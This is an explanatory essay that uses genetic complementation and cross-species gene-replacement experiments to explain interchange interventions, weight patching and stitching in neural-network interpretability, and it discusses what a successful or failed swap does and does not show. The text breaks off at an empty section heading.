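# Swap tests of shared function in neural networks, and what genetic complementation teaches about them

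## What does a swap test ask, and what could "same function" mean?

In a swap test, researchers replace one part of a system, or the signal that the part carries, and check whether the system's behaviour stays the same, recovers or changes in a predicted way. The replacement comes from a donor and goes into a host. Geneticists have used such tests since the 1940s, at first to find out which mutations damage the same gene, and later also to find out whether genes from different species do the same job. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs, now run similar tests on these networks. The result is often easy to observe, such as a colony that grew or a model that answered "Paris", but harder to interpret.

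### A yeast cell and a language model

A gene is a stretch of DNA with the instructions for a product, usually a protein. Different versions of the same gene are called alleles. The wild type is the normal reference form of a gene or organism. The phenotype is the trait geneticists score, such as eye colour or growth. Many organisms carry two copies of each gene, and a mutation is recessive if one normal copy is enough to hide its effect.

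In the 1980s Melanie Lee and Paul Nurse looked for a human version of *cdc2*, a gene that controls cell division in fission yeast. They started with yeast carrying a temperature-sensitive allele of *cdc2*, which works at low temperature but fails at high temperature, so that the cells stop dividing. Lee and Nurse (1987), in *Complementation used to clone a human homologue*, put a large collection of human genes into these cells and selected those that could grow in the heat. Nurse (2017) later recalled how long it took to believe the colony that appeared. It might have been a contaminant, or yeast whose own gene had mutated back. The introduced DNA might have picked up a yeast gene. Or many copies of a human gene unrelated to *cdc2* could have masked the defect. An earlier search through the yeast's own DNA had first turned up a different gene, *suc1*, that made up for the loss of *cdc2*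 in this way. The sequence settled the question, because over 60% of the amino acids in the yeast and human proteins matched, and the proteins differed in length by a single amino acid.

The other example involves a language model, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vector at every position. Inside each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each component does, and these stay the same for every prompt. An activation is the vector that a layer or component outputs on a given input, so it changes with the prompt.

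Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, ran a model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and saved the activation at the token "Tower" in layer 20. They then ran the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model normally completes with "Rome", and inserted the saved activation at the same layer. The model answered "Paris". When they applied the model's final output step directly to the saved activation, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. The activation was therefore not just the word "Paris" in another form, and the host's later layers seem to have helped turn the landmark into a city.

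### Three meanings of "same function"

Nurse concluded from the rescue and the sequence together that the yeast and human genes "were the same". Most people would say that they have the same function, which could mean at least three things.

One meaning is **same input-output behaviour**, where two things return the same outputs when given the same inputs. An experimenter can check this by running them side by side, without any swap. Two things can pass this check and still compute their outputs differently. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 for false or 1 for true, and reports whether both are true. It gets all four cases right, but it doesn't follow the obvious algorithm of keeping the two inputs apart, one in each of its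 two hidden units, and then combining them. A swap shows this. The network is run on (0, 1), but its first unit is given the value it takes on (1, 1). If that unit held the first input, the answer would now be "true". Instead, the two units hold about 0.60 and 0.94, their sum falls short of the threshold of 1.8, and the answer is "false".

The guess was nearly right, though. The network's first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of the two. When Geiger and colleagues undid the rotation and swapped along the new axes, every swap gave the result the algorithm predicts. The network does keep its inputs separate, but along those axes rather than in individual units, so anyone running a swap test first has to decide what counts as a part.

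Two parts are **interchangeable** in a host if it works as well with one as with the other. The *cdc2* rescue bears most directly on this claim. Interchangeable parts can still differ on inputs the host never presents, or in ways it ignores. Parts that behave alike in isolation can also fail to be interchangeable. For example, a human enzyme could catalyse the right reaction in a test tube but fail in yeast because it does not bind to the yeast proteins around it. Kachroo, Vandeloo and colleagues (2022), in *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution*, name such missing contacts as a likely reason why some human genes cannot replace their yeast counterparts.

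Two parts have a **shared mechanism** if they produce their effect by the same internal steps from the same information. Lee and Nurse claimed only that "elements of the mechanism" controlling cell division were likely to be conserved between yeast and humans. A part can pass every swap test and still work by a different mechanism. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence makes another true, where the sentences differ in a single word (such as "dog" and "mammal"). They found a piece of the model's activations that behaved in every swap as if it held a yes-or-no value for whether one word entails the other, but closer analysis showed that it held the identities of the two words. Transferring both identities also transfers the relation between the words, so either possibility would give the same swap results.

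A failed swap does not rule out shared mechanism either. If you shuffle the order of the units in one of two identical networks and rewire the connections to match, the two networks still compute the same thing by the same steps. But moving a single layer from one to the other will usually break the host, because the host's next layer is wired for a different order of units.

### Interchangeability in symbols

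Since swap tests mostly measure interchangeability, the word deserves an exact definition. Let $H$ be a host with a slot for one part, and write $H[p]$ for the host with part $p$ in the slot. Let $X$ be a set of inputs or conditions, $m$ a measure of what the host does, and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance. Then $p$ and $q$ are interchangeable in $H$, on $X$, under $m$ and within $\varepsilon$, if

$$|m(H[p],x) - m(H[q],x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X.$$

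Experimenters often settle for an average over $X$, which is more lenient, since a few bad failures can disappear among many successes.

Suppose the host adds 1 to whatever the part returns, part $p$ doubles its input, and part $q$ squares it. On the inputs 0 and 2, the host outputs 1 and 5 with either part, so the two are interchangeable even at zero tolerance. If we also test the input 3, the host outputs 7 with $p$ and 10 with $q$, so the swap fails for any tolerance below 3. But if the measure records only whether the output exceeds 6, the swap passes on all three inputs, even though $p$ and $q$ still compute different functions.

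The same thing happens with real genes. In *Systematic Humanization of the Yeast Cytoskeleton*, Garge, Laurent and colleagues (2020) used temperature-sensitive yeast strains that grow at 25 °C but fail at 37 °C. If $X$ contains only the lower temperature and the measure is growth, such an allele can look like the wild type. The choice of measure matters as much. All the human septins (proteins of the cell's internal scaffold) they assayed could restore mating to yeast without the gene *CDC10*, but only four of 13 restored the gene's role in meiosis, the division that produces spores.

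Under this definition, if $p$ is interchangeable with $q$, and $q$ with $r$, it does not follow that $p$ is interchangeable with $r$ unless the tolerance is zero. Each pair may differ by $\varepsilon$, which leaves $p$ and $r$ up to $2\varepsilon$ apart. The success of a human gene in yeast also does not establish that the yeast gene would work in a human cell, because the human cell is a different $H$. Finally, if the host does just as well with the slot empty, any harmless part is trivially interchangeable with any other. This is why the *cdc2* experiment needed a mutant that could not grow in the heat by itself.

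### What moves in a network swap

In a network, the thing that moves may be the value a component outputs, the component's weights, or a whole block of layers.

Swapping values is the easiest, because it needs only one network and two inputs. Interpretability researchers call it an interchange intervention or activation patching. Geiger and colleagues define it as running a network on a base input while forcing chosen activations to take the values they would have on a source input. The chosen activations can belong to a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which uses the words "donor" and "rescue", gives a typical procedure for heads. The experimenters store a head's output on a donor prompt and use it to replace that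 head's output on the target prompt, while all other heads, all other positions and all MLPs run unmodified.

The head's weights stay in the host, and the experimenter overrides only its output. Usually the same head produced both the original value and its replacement, so the experiment cannot show that one head could perform another's function. It tests what information a value carries and how the rest of the network uses it. Researchers with a specific algorithm in mind can also measure how often the outcome matches the algorithm's prediction, a score called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

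Biology has similar experiments, but they don't replace genes. *A Journey through Time on the Discovery of Cell Cycle Regulation* describes one from 1971, in which Yoshio Masui's team injected a little cytoplasm from a mature frog egg into an oocyte (an immature egg cell) that had paused at an early stage of division. The oocyte then moved on to the later stage. The injection transferred a signal that the mature egg had already made and left the oocyte's genes unchanged.

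A weight transplant is closer to what Lee and Nurse did. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a base model and a version of it trained further to follow instructions. They copied the weights of one head or neuron from the trained version into the base model, kept the input fixed, and measured how much of the trained model's internal "follow this instruction" state this reproduced, as a fraction of the gap between the two models. Even with a weight transplant, they had to decide which weights to count as part of the head or neuron. For a neuron they copied all its incoming and outgoing weights, but for a head they copied only two of its weight matrices, because in some models several heads share the others.

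They moved weights because value swaps can give the wrong picture of where an ability resides. A head may only collect or amplify a signal that earlier components produced. In that case, copying the head's output from the trained model into the base model may restore the behaviour, but copying its weights may have little effect because the base model's earlier layers don't produce that signal.

Stitching moves more of a network, joining the early layers of one to the late layers of another through a stitching layer, a small trained map that translates between their internal vectors. The idea extends beyond pairs of networks. Sexton and Love (2022) passed recorded brain activity through a linear map into a layer of an image-recognition network and checked whether the network could still name the objects. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, the philosophers Grujičić and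 Illari see this as a very standard way of discovering mechanisms, "substituting parts in and out of systems", and count it as progress. They do not think it yet explains how the brain recognises objects, partly because another intervention study matched brain areas to network layers differently.

Weight transplants and stitching resemble gene replacement because the inserted part has to do its own work in the host. A transplanted head must compute something useful from the input it gets from the host, just as the human gene had to produce a protein that worked among yeast proteins. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter supplies a result that has already been computed. Stitching resembles gene replacement less closely than weight transplants do, because the trained map gives the inserted part help that a gene in a foreign cell does not normally get.

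### Two opposite readings of rescue

Rescue means restoring normal behaviour in a damaged system by adding something to it. Geneticists draw two seemingly contradictory conclusions from rescue.

A geneticist uses a complementation test to find out whether two mutant strains with the same recessive phenotype have faults in the same gene. Suppose red eyes in a fruit fly require working copies of two genes, A and B, and two pure-breeding strains both have white eyes. If crossing them produces red-eyed offspring, each parent must have supplied the working copy that the other lacked, so one strain has a fault in A and the other in B. If the offspring have white eyes, the fault probably lies in the same gene. There are exceptions, and the cis-trans test catches some of them by also putting both mutations on one chromosome for comparison. As a rule, though, rescue (here, red-eyed offspring) suggests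 that the two mutations lie in *different* genes.

In gene replacement, rescue suggests that the added gene does the *same* job as the missing one. As in the complementation test, the host recovers because something supplied what it lacked. But the complementation test compares two kinds of damage, while gene replacement compares the added gene with the one it replaces.

This is easy to get wrong because geneticists say "complement" in both cases. Lee and Nurse use "complementation" in the title of a paper about replacement, and Kachroo and colleagues write of a human gene's ability to "complement (replace)" its yeast counterpart. A reader who knows only the rule for crosses would take the *cdc2* result as evidence that the human and yeast genes do different things.

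When interpretability researchers restore a model's correct answer by patching in an activation from an undamaged run, they infer that the activation supplied what was missing, as geneticists do with a replacement gene. A network version of the complementation test would instead combine two damaged copies of one network, and a recovery would suggest that the damage was in different components.

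## When does a complementation test show that two mutations lie in the same gene?

A complementation test combines two mutant genomes in one organism. Geneticists need it because a search for mutants usually finds many with the same phenotype, and the phenotype alone does not show how many different genes are mutated. A hundred worms that move badly could have mutations in a single gene or in as many as a hundred different genes.

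### The cross and its reading

The geneticist starts with two pure-breeding mutants, one carrying the mutation $m_1$ and the other $m_2$. She first crosses each to the wild type. If the offspring look normal, the mutation is recessive. Then she crosses the two mutants with each other, so that every offspring inherits $m_1$ from one parent and $m_2$ from the other.

If the mutations lie in different genes, they complement each other, as in the white-eyed flies described earlier. The offspring is a double heterozygote, with one mutant and one normal copy of each gene. If both mutations lie in the same gene, the offspring has two differently damaged copies of it and no normal one.

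The geneticist sees only the phenotype and infers from it whether some gene has no working copy. Most of the test's errors come from this inference, because an organism can look normal even when both copies of a gene are faulty, or look mutant even when it has a working copy of every gene.

### Lewis, Benzer and the cistron

The full test grew out of a puzzle about what a gene is. In the early 1940s, many geneticists assumed that the unit of function was also the smallest unit of recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes as eggs or sperm form. Edward Lewis was studying *Star* and *asteroid*, two fruit fly mutations that affect the eyes and that geneticists had considered versions of one gene. By raising very large numbers of flies, he found rare offspring in which recombination had separated the two mutations. Recombination had also produced chromosomes with both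 mutations. Flies with *Star* on one chromosome and *asteroid* on the matching one had much smaller eyes than flies with both mutations on the same chromosome, although both kinds of fly carried the same mutations and the same normal DNA.

Lewis later found a clearer case in the *white* gene. The *white-apricot* allele is hypomorphic. Miller, Miller and Hawley (2023) explain in *Genetic Theory and Analysis* that it produces some of the protein needed for red eyes but less than the wild type does, so flies with *white-apricot* on one chromosome and a null allele on the other have orange eyes. When Lewis put both mutations on the same chromosome and left the other normal, the flies had red eyes.

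Geneticists call the arrangement with both mutations on one chromosome *cis*, and the arrangement with one on each *trans*. The ordinary complementation test examines only the *trans* arrangement, and the *cis* arrangement is its control:

| | *Trans*: one mutation on each chromosome | *Cis*: both mutations on one chromosome |
|---|---|---|
| Same gene | no intact copy | one intact copy |
| Different genes | one intact copy of each | one intact copy of each |

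Organisms with the two mutations in *cis* and in *trans* should look different if the mutations lie in the same gene, and alike if they lie in different genes, because then the number of working copies of each gene is the same either way. If the organism is equally mutant in both arrangements, the *trans* result is therefore no evidence for a single gene. One of the mutations may not be fully recessive, or the organism may not cope with half the normal dose of two genes at once.

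In the 1950s Seymour Benzer applied this test to T4, a virus that infects bacteria. Mutations in a region of its DNA called rII change the plaques, the clear patches that the virus makes in a layer of bacteria. They also stop it from multiplying in one bacterial strain that the wild type can infect. Because a virus has no second set of chromosomes, Benzer brought two mutant genomes together by infecting the same cell with both viruses. EBSCO's *Complementation and allelism* describes a quick version called the spot test. The experimenter mixes bacteria with one mutant virus, spreads them on a plate, and later adds a drop containing another mutant, so that some cells under the drop receive both.

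If the mutants complement, cells infected with both burst and release new virus, and the spot clears. If they do not, the spot stays cloudy, except perhaps for a few plaques where recombination has rebuilt a wild-type virus. The test can therefore distinguish the unit of function from the unit of recombination, which geneticists had treated as the same, because mutations that recombine with each other may still fail to complement.

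Benzer's rII mutants fell into two groups, A and B. A mutant from A and a mutant from B could multiply together, but two mutants from the same group could not. For the *cis* control, he infected cells with the wild type and a virus carrying both mutations, and these cells produced virus. In 1957 he named the unit identified by the test a cistron, after *cis* and *trans*. A cistron is a stretch of DNA within which two recessive mutations give a mutant phenotype in *trans* but not in *cis*. Benzer did not have to know the boundaries between functional parts in advance, because he could infer them from the test results. By this definition, a cistron is a unit of function only in the sense that its damaged copies cannot make up for each other. The definition does not specify what the product does or how.

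### From pairs to groups

With more than two mutants, geneticists cross them in pairs and record the results in a matrix. An open textbook from ROTEL gives an example with six strains that have defects in flower colour. In the matrix below, a plus means the offspring had normal flowers, and a minus means they did not.

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | + | + | + | − | − |
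| **2** | | + | + | + | + |
| **3** | | | − | + | + |
| **4** | | | | + | + |
| **5** | | | | | − |

Strain 1 fails to complement strains 5 and 6, which also fail to complement each other, so the three form one group. Strains 3 and 4 form another, and strain 2, which complements all the others, forms a third. The three groups indicate at least three genes for flower colour. There may be more, because a seventh strain could complement all six and start a new group.

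Sorting mutations this way only works if the minuses are consistent. If strain 1 complemented neither 5 nor 6, but 5 and 6 complemented each other, the geneticist would have to ignore a plus to put all three in one group, or a minus to split them. Real matrices sometimes contain such triples, which are useful warnings that the sorting can fail.

The best-known early sorting of mutations in an animal is Sydney Brenner's work on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. He exposed worms to a chemical that causes mutations and reported on the mutants in 1974. According to *Complementation* (Yook, 2005), he placed 256 mutations into 77 groups. Crossing every pair would have taken 32,640 crosses. Brenner avoided most of them by first mapping the mutations to regions of the chromosomes, since two mutations that map far apart cannot be in the same gene. Mapping also gives evidence about location that does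 not depend on the phenotype of a double heterozygote.

### What the reading takes for granted

The most important assumption is that both mutations are recessive. A dominant mutation shows its effect even when a normal copy of the gene is present, so every cross that includes it gives mutant offspring, whichever gene the other mutation is in. Yook allows an exception for semidominant mutations, as long as organisms with one mutant copy look clearly different from organisms with two.

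Miller and colleagues explain why mutations that reduce a gene's activity are so often recessive. Many genes encode enzymes, and in a living cell the supply of starting material usually limits how fast an enzyme works, so half the enzyme can make almost as much product. This argument does not hold for proteins that the cell needs in a fixed quantity. Flies with one null copy of a *Minute* gene, which encodes part of the ribosome (the cell's machine for making proteins), develop slowly and have short, thin bristles. With half as much of one ribosomal protein, the fly apparently makes only half as many ribosomes.

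Mutations in the same gene can produce different phenotypes, so a geneticist who crosses only similar-looking mutants will miss some pairs whose mutations lie in the same gene. Offspring can also look worse than either parent. For example, the worm gene *sqt-1* encodes a collagen in the outer skin. Worms with two copies of its allele *sc100* look normal, but worms with one copy of *sc100* and no other copy of the gene are slightly short and fat.

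A further assumption is that each mutation damages only one gene. This fails for some mutations in the worm genes *cha-1* and *unc-17*. *cha-1* encodes an enzyme that makes the nerve signal acetylcholine, and *unc-17* encodes a protein that loads acetylcholine into vesicles, the small packets from which nerve cells release it. Mutants of the two genes look very similar. Most *unc-17* mutations complement *cha-1* mutations, but three do not. Molecular work showed that the two genes are neighbours that share a stretch of DNA at the start. One of the three mutations is a deletion between the genes that probably disturbs both, and the other two map to the shared stretch. Yook concludes that the three are alleles of both genes, so the test correctly grouped them with each, even though the genes make different proteins.

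### When two mutations in one gene complement

Geneticists call it intragenic complementation when two mutations in the same gene give normal offspring. The *cis* control does not reveal it, because the organism looks normal in both *trans* and *cis*, just as it would if the mutations were in different genes.

One reason two mutations in the same gene can complement each other is that some proteins are assemblies of several copies of the same chain. An organism with two mutant alleles makes two faulty versions of the chain, and these can join in mixed assemblies that neither parent could form. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed in 1964 that a mixed assembly can work even when assemblies of either version alone fail. Later writers describe the mechanism in different ways. Yook describes it as "good corrects bad", in which one chain helps another, which would otherwise misfold, hold its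 shape. Lo, Cromie and colleagues (2026), in *Functional profiling of 2,193 ASS1 missense variants*, explain it by where the faults end up. If two neighbouring chains contribute to each active site (the place where the enzyme carries out its reaction), a mixed assembly can have both faults in some active sites and neither in others.

The second mechanism can work with just two chains. Suppose each active site needs a pocket from one chain and a loop from the other, and one allele produces chains with a broken pocket while the other produces chains with a broken loop. If both chains come from the same allele, neither site works. In a mixed pair, one site gets both broken parts and the other gets both good ones. If chains pair at random, half of the pairs are mixed and half of the sites in those pairs work, so a quarter of all sites work. That would be plenty for many enzymes, for the same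 reason that most enzyme mutations are recessive.

Lo and colleagues tested this on human argininosuccinate synthetase, an enzyme made of four identical chains that helps the body dispose of ammonia. They used yeast that lacked its own version of the enzyme, so the cells could grow without added arginine only if the human enzyme worked. They took three variants with changes in the loop and seven with changes in or near the pocket, none of which worked alone, and mated yeast strains to combine them in pairs. Pairs of loop variants failed, and so did pairs of pocket variants, but yeast with one of each consistently recovered substantial growth. The outcome depended on which region each change was in, as the model predicts.

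For some enzymes this is common. In *Predicting epistasis across proteins by structural logic*, Tang, Cromie and colleagues (2026) found thousands of complementing pairs in human argininosuccinate lyase, another enzyme of the same pathway. Their institute, PNRI (2024), had earlier reported on about 3,600 combinations involving changes at the active site. In about 2,200 of them, two variants that were inactive on their own gave nearly normal activity together, so the usual rule would give the wrong answer for most of these combinations. Tang and colleagues found that recovery depended on how the active site is put together, not on the chemistry of the substituted amino acids. At least for this enzyme, this favours the idea that faults collect in some sites over the idea that one chain corrects another's shape. They estimate that their prediction method could extend to at least 4% of human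 proteins.

The worm gene *let-2* may be a case of correction. It encodes a chain of a tissue-supporting collagen, which is built from three chains wound together. The mildest allele, *b246*, complements every other known *let-2* allele, so the usual rule would place it in a separate gene. Its mutation lies in a stretch of the chain that tolerates heat relatively well. Yook raises the possibility that chains with this mild fault help stabilise assemblies that contain a worse one.

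Both explanations require each allele to make a protein. Miller and colleagues point out that even a null allele may produce all or part of a protein, though one without any activity. Two such alleles can complement each other, but an allele that makes no protein cannot contribute to a mixed assembly. Geneticists who suspect intragenic complementation can therefore cross each mutation to a complete deletion of the gene. If both mutations fail to complement the deletion, they are probably in the same gene, even if they complement each other.

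A gene can also do separate jobs in separate tissues, and a mutation may disrupt one job while sparing the rest. *lin-3* encodes a signalling protein that the worm needs for its vulva, for the male's mating structures and for fertility. The allele *e1417* has a fault in an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that switches a gene on in particular cells, and it disrupts only the vulva. The allele *n1058* strongly disrupts the male structures but barely affects the vulva. Worms with one copy of each have a normal vulva because *n1058* supplies the signal there. Similarly, worms with one class of *gld-1* mutation make only sperm, and worms with another class make only eggs, but worms with one mutation of each class make both and look normal. The two mutant proteins work well enough for different tasks, without either repairing the other.

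The *lin-3* alleles form an inconsistent triple. The null allele *n1059* fails to complement both *e1417* and *n1058*, although these two complement each other for the vulva. The *cha-1* and *unc-17* mutations form the same pattern, with three alleles that fail to complement both *cha-1* and *unc-17* mutations. Complementation crosses can show that two functions are separable, but not whether they belong to one product or two, because one gene with two separable functions gives the same results as two neighbouring genes and a mutation that damages both. In each case, geneticists needed molecular evidence to tell which they had.

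Mutations can also complement because the cross lowers the amount of something harmful. The *sqt-1* allele *sc101* makes an abnormal collagen, and worms with two copies have a defective tail and roll weakly as they move. Worms with two copies of the null allele *sc103* also have tail defects, but worms with one copy of each allele look normal. The null allele adds no normal collagen, but it replaces one of the two sources of abnormal collagen, and half the amount seems to be harmless. The rescue therefore does not show what either allele can do.

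In flies, the two copies of a gene can even interact through their DNA, because paired chromosomes lie side by side in ordinary body cells, not only in the cells that make eggs and sperm. If one copy has a working enhancer but a broken start site, and the other has a working start site but no enhancer, the enhancer on the first copy can sometimes switch on the second. Lewis described such effects in 1954 and called them transvection. He recognised them because the complementation weakened when he rearranged the chromosomes so that they could no longer pair properly, even though the mutations were unchanged.

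### When mutations in different genes fail to complement

The opposite error, non-allelic non-complementation, occurs when an organism has a normal copy of each of two genes and still looks mutant. Geneticists can usually tell that the mutations are in different genes by mapping them to different places. If the genes are close neighbours, the *cis* control helps, since the organism will look mutant in both arrangements. Neither method explains why one normal copy of each gene is not enough.

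In the late 1980s Margaret Fuller, Tim Stearns and David Botstein put forward two explanations, which Yook calls the dosage model and the poison model. In the dosage model, the organism can cope with half the normal amount of either product but not with half of both. In the poison model, at least one allele makes a faulty protein that still binds to its normal partners and ties them up in assemblies that do not work. One such allele causes no visible trouble by itself, but a second mutation removes the remaining spare capacity.

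A numerical example shows how the two models differ. Suppose a cell needs a complex of one protein A and one protein B, which bind tightly, and a normal cell makes 100 copies of each. A null allele makes no protein, and a poison allele makes a protein that binds as tightly as the normal one but does not work.

| Mutant alleles in the organism | Working A / faulty A | Working B / faulty B | Working complexes |
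|---|---|---|---|
| One null of A | 50 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 50 |
| One null of A, one null of B | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 50 |
| One poison of A | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 | 50 |
| One poison of A, one null of B | 50 / 50 | 50 / 0 | 25 |
| One poison of A, one poison of B | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 25 |

If the cell needs 40 working complexes, two null alleles, which make no protein, still complement each other. Complementation fails only when a cross combines a poison allele with a mutation in the other gene. If binding is weak, however, the number of complexes depends roughly on the amount of A multiplied by the amount of B, so halving both leaves a quarter, and two null alleles can fail to complement. To tell the models apart, geneticists replace the original mutations with null alleles. If the organism still looks mutant, low dosage is enough to explain it. If it now looks normal, at least one of the original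 alleles was doing active harm.

Yook, Proulx and Jorgensen made this comparison in *Rules of nonallelic noncomplementation at the synapse in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2001). They studied *unc-13* and *unc-64*, two worm genes whose proteins bind to each other and prepare vesicles of acetylcholine for release. The drug aldicarb stops the worm from breaking down acetylcholine, which then builds up and paralyses it. Worms that release less acetylcholine take longer to become paralysed, so resistance to aldicarb is a sensitive measure of faulty release.

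Null alleles of *unc-13* and *unc-64* complemented each other fully, so the worms could cope with half the normal dose of both proteins. But *n2813*, a partly working allele of *unc-13*, failed to complement a partly working allele of *unc-64*.

A mixed cross suggests that the faulty UNC-13 protein acts as a poison, because *n2813* also failed to complement the null allele of *unc-64*. So worms in which one copy of the *unc-13* gene made faulty protein did worse than worms in which that copy made none, which is hard to explain by a shortage of UNC-13. Yook suggests that the faulty protein binds normal partners and keeps them out of working complexes, much as in the fourth row of the table.

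The strongest failures to complement were between genes whose proteins are known to bind each other. But *n2813* also failed to complement mutations in genes whose proteins are not known to touch UNC-13, including *unc-104* and *dpy-23*, which affect how much of the vesicle machinery is present at the synapse (where a nerve cell passes on its signal). Interfering with the release step seems to leave the synapse sensitive to other shortages in the same process. A failure to complement therefore does not show that two proteins are in contact.

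*n2813* did, however, complement mutations in *cha-1* and *unc-17*, whose products make and load acetylcholine, and in a gene for synapse development. These genes also matter for nerve signalling, but they play no direct part in the cycle in which vesicles release their contents and form again. If *n2813* had made the worms so fragile that any second mutation caused a defect, it should have failed to complement these mutations as well. Yook, Proulx and Jorgensen concluded that non-complementation can identify genes that act in a common physiological process, which is a much looser kind of shared function than belonging to the same gene.

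Dietzel, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2012) also found a true dosage effect in yeast, reported in *MTH1 and RGT1 demonstrate combined haploinsufficiency in regulation of the hexose transporter*. Haploinsufficiency means that one working copy of a gene is not enough. Their yeast lacked Snf3, a sensor for low levels of glucose. Without it, the proteins Mth1 and Rgt1 keep the genes for sugar transporters switched off, and the yeast grows poorly on low glucose. Deleting both copies of either *MTH1* or *RGT1* allows the transporter genes to switch on and restores growth, so growth is the mutant phenotype in this system.

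Dietzel and colleagues noticed that yeast with one faulty copy of each gene (double heterozygotes) also grew. Since the faulty alleles could have been making a harmful protein, they replaced them with complete deletions, and the yeast still grew. Less of the repressing complex was therefore enough to explain the result. They also found that the activity of the control region of *HXT2*, one of the transporter genes, rose from 2.8 units in yeast without the sensor to 26.6 in the double heterozygote, compared with 323.8 in the wild type. With this reduced repression, activity reached only about 8% of the wild-type level, but growth clearly improved.

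How recessive the deletions looked depended on the growth medium. On one medium, deleting one copy of *RGT1* or *MTH1* had no visible effect. On another, yeast missing one copy of *RGT1* grew noticeably better, and yeast missing one copy of *MTH1* grew slightly better. The first assumption of the complementation test is that the mutations are recessive, but a mutation can be recessive under some conditions and not others. Checking recessiveness under one set of conditions and running the cross under another could therefore give a misleading result.

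Another example comes from fruit flies, where the protein Slit, made at the midline of the embryo, repels growing nerve fibres that carry its receptor, Robo. Kidd, Bland and Goodman reported in 1999 that fibres stray across the midline in embryos with only one working copy of each gene. Slit and Robo do different jobs in the same mechanism, and we wouldn't expect one to replace the other. Two mutations may thus fail to complement even when they affect parts that are not interchangeable.

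How common such dosage effects are depends on which genes geneticists test. Haarer, Viggiano and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling complex genetic interactions in a simple eukaryotic genome*, removed one copy of the yeast gene for actin, the protein that forms filaments inside the cell. They combined this deletion with single-copy deletions of about 4,800 other genes, and 208 of the combinations (about 4%) made the yeast grow worse. Many of the 208 genes had known links to actin, and almost half caused defects in the actin filaments when missing entirely. But the list also included many genes for ribosomal proteins, so the link to actin could be indirect.

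In *Sometimes the result is not the answer* (2006), Hawley and Gilliland call the complementation test "highly effective and accurate in most cases", but warn that it can mislead in both directions. They think failures to complement are less useful for discovering which proteins work together. After geneticists understood these failures, many ran large searches for them, hoping to find the partners of a particular protein. Hawley and Gilliland found that searches starting with a semidominant mutation, which already causes a mild defect in a single copy, had worked far better. These searches look for mutations in other genes that make the defect worse. They find genes whose products interact physically or functionally with the first gene's product, and the second mutation need not be in the same gene or produce the same phenotype.

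## What does it show when a gene from one species works in another?

In a gene replacement assay, researchers disable a gene in one species and supply the corresponding gene from another. The added gene is usually an ortholog, meaning that it and the disabled gene descend from one gene in a common ancestor of the two species. Paralogs are genes that arose by duplication within a genome.

Biologists often infer what a human gene does from what its ortholog does in yeast, flies or worms. This relies on the ortholog-function conjecture, the idea that orthologs have broadly the same function even in very different organisms. Kachroo and colleagues call replacing one ortholog with the other a strict test of conserved function, because two orthologs can do similar jobs in their own species and still fail to work in each other's.

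### From missing gene to growing colony

Most of these assays use baker's yeast, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about a billion years ago. Researchers usually pick a gene that yeast cannot grow without, so that growth shows whether the human gene can replace it. They copy the protein-coding part of the human gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that the cell carries alongside its chromosomes. They place this coding part behind a promoter, the stretch of DNA that determines when and how strongly the cell reads the gene.

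They then have to disable or remove the yeast gene. To disable it, they can use a temperature-sensitive allele, as Lee and Nurse did, or put the gene under a promoter that a drug switches off. To remove it completely, they can start with yeast that has two sets of chromosomes but only one copy of the gene. When these cells form spores, half the spores inherit no copy and can grow only if the human gene works.

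*Recessive, pathogenic AARS1 variants display variable loss-of-function and dominant-negative effects* describes a typical assay. *AARS1* encodes an enzyme that human cells need to build proteins, and its yeast ortholog is *ALA1*. The experimenters used yeast in which the drug doxycycline switches off *ALA1*, and added a plasmid carrying a copy of *AARS1* that the sugar galactose switches on. On a plate with both doxycycline and galactose, the yeast grew. It did not grow when the plasmid carried a null allele of *AARS1*, which showed that the drug had removed enough of the yeast enzyme for growth to depend on the human one. When the plasmid carried *ALA1* instead, the yeast grew better than it did with *AARS1*, so the plasmid itself did not explain the weaker growth with the human gene. The human enzyme can therefore replace the yeast one, but not perfectly.

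The result can depend on how researchers disable the yeast gene. Ahammed, Fasken and colleagues (2025), in *Humanized Saccharomyces cerevisiae provides a facile and effective tool*, studied the RNA exosome, a protein complex that trims and destroys RNA. The human gene *EXOSC4* rescued yeast when they switched off the promoter controlling the yeast's own version, *RRP41*, but not when the yeast lacked *RRP41* altogether. They conclude that the human protein can do some of the yeast protein's work but not all of it. Switching a gene off may also leave a little of its protein behind, so the human protein has less to replace.

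### Promoter and location

Many plasmids use a promoter that is always strongly on, so the cell makes plenty of the human protein, but possibly too much or at the wrong time. Researchers can instead use the gene-editing method CRISPR to insert the human coding sequence at the native locus, the yeast gene's own place on the chromosome, where the yeast gene's promoter controls it.

Garge and colleagues found that whether a human gene works in yeast can depend on how it is expressed. Two human genes for β-tubulin, a building block of the fibres that pull chromosomes apart, failed when expressed from a plasmid with a constant promoter, but both supported normal growth when inserted at the yeast gene's native locus. Yeast with only the human versions could also form spores, of which 84% to 94% survived, compared with about 88% for the wild type. The human gene *UROS*, which helps make heme, is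 toxic to yeast under a foreign promoter, but Kachroo and colleagues report that it works under the yeast gene's own regulation.

A gene that fails on a plasmid may therefore still encode a protein that works in the right amount. Plasmids with many copies per cell, like the one in the *AARS1* experiment, can produce the opposite error, because a large supply of a weak protein may be enough for growth. Testing the gene at the native locus avoids both problems, but success there shows only that the human protein works. The experiment doesn't include the human gene's own promoter, so it cannot show whether the two species regulate the gene in the same way.

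### The first large screen

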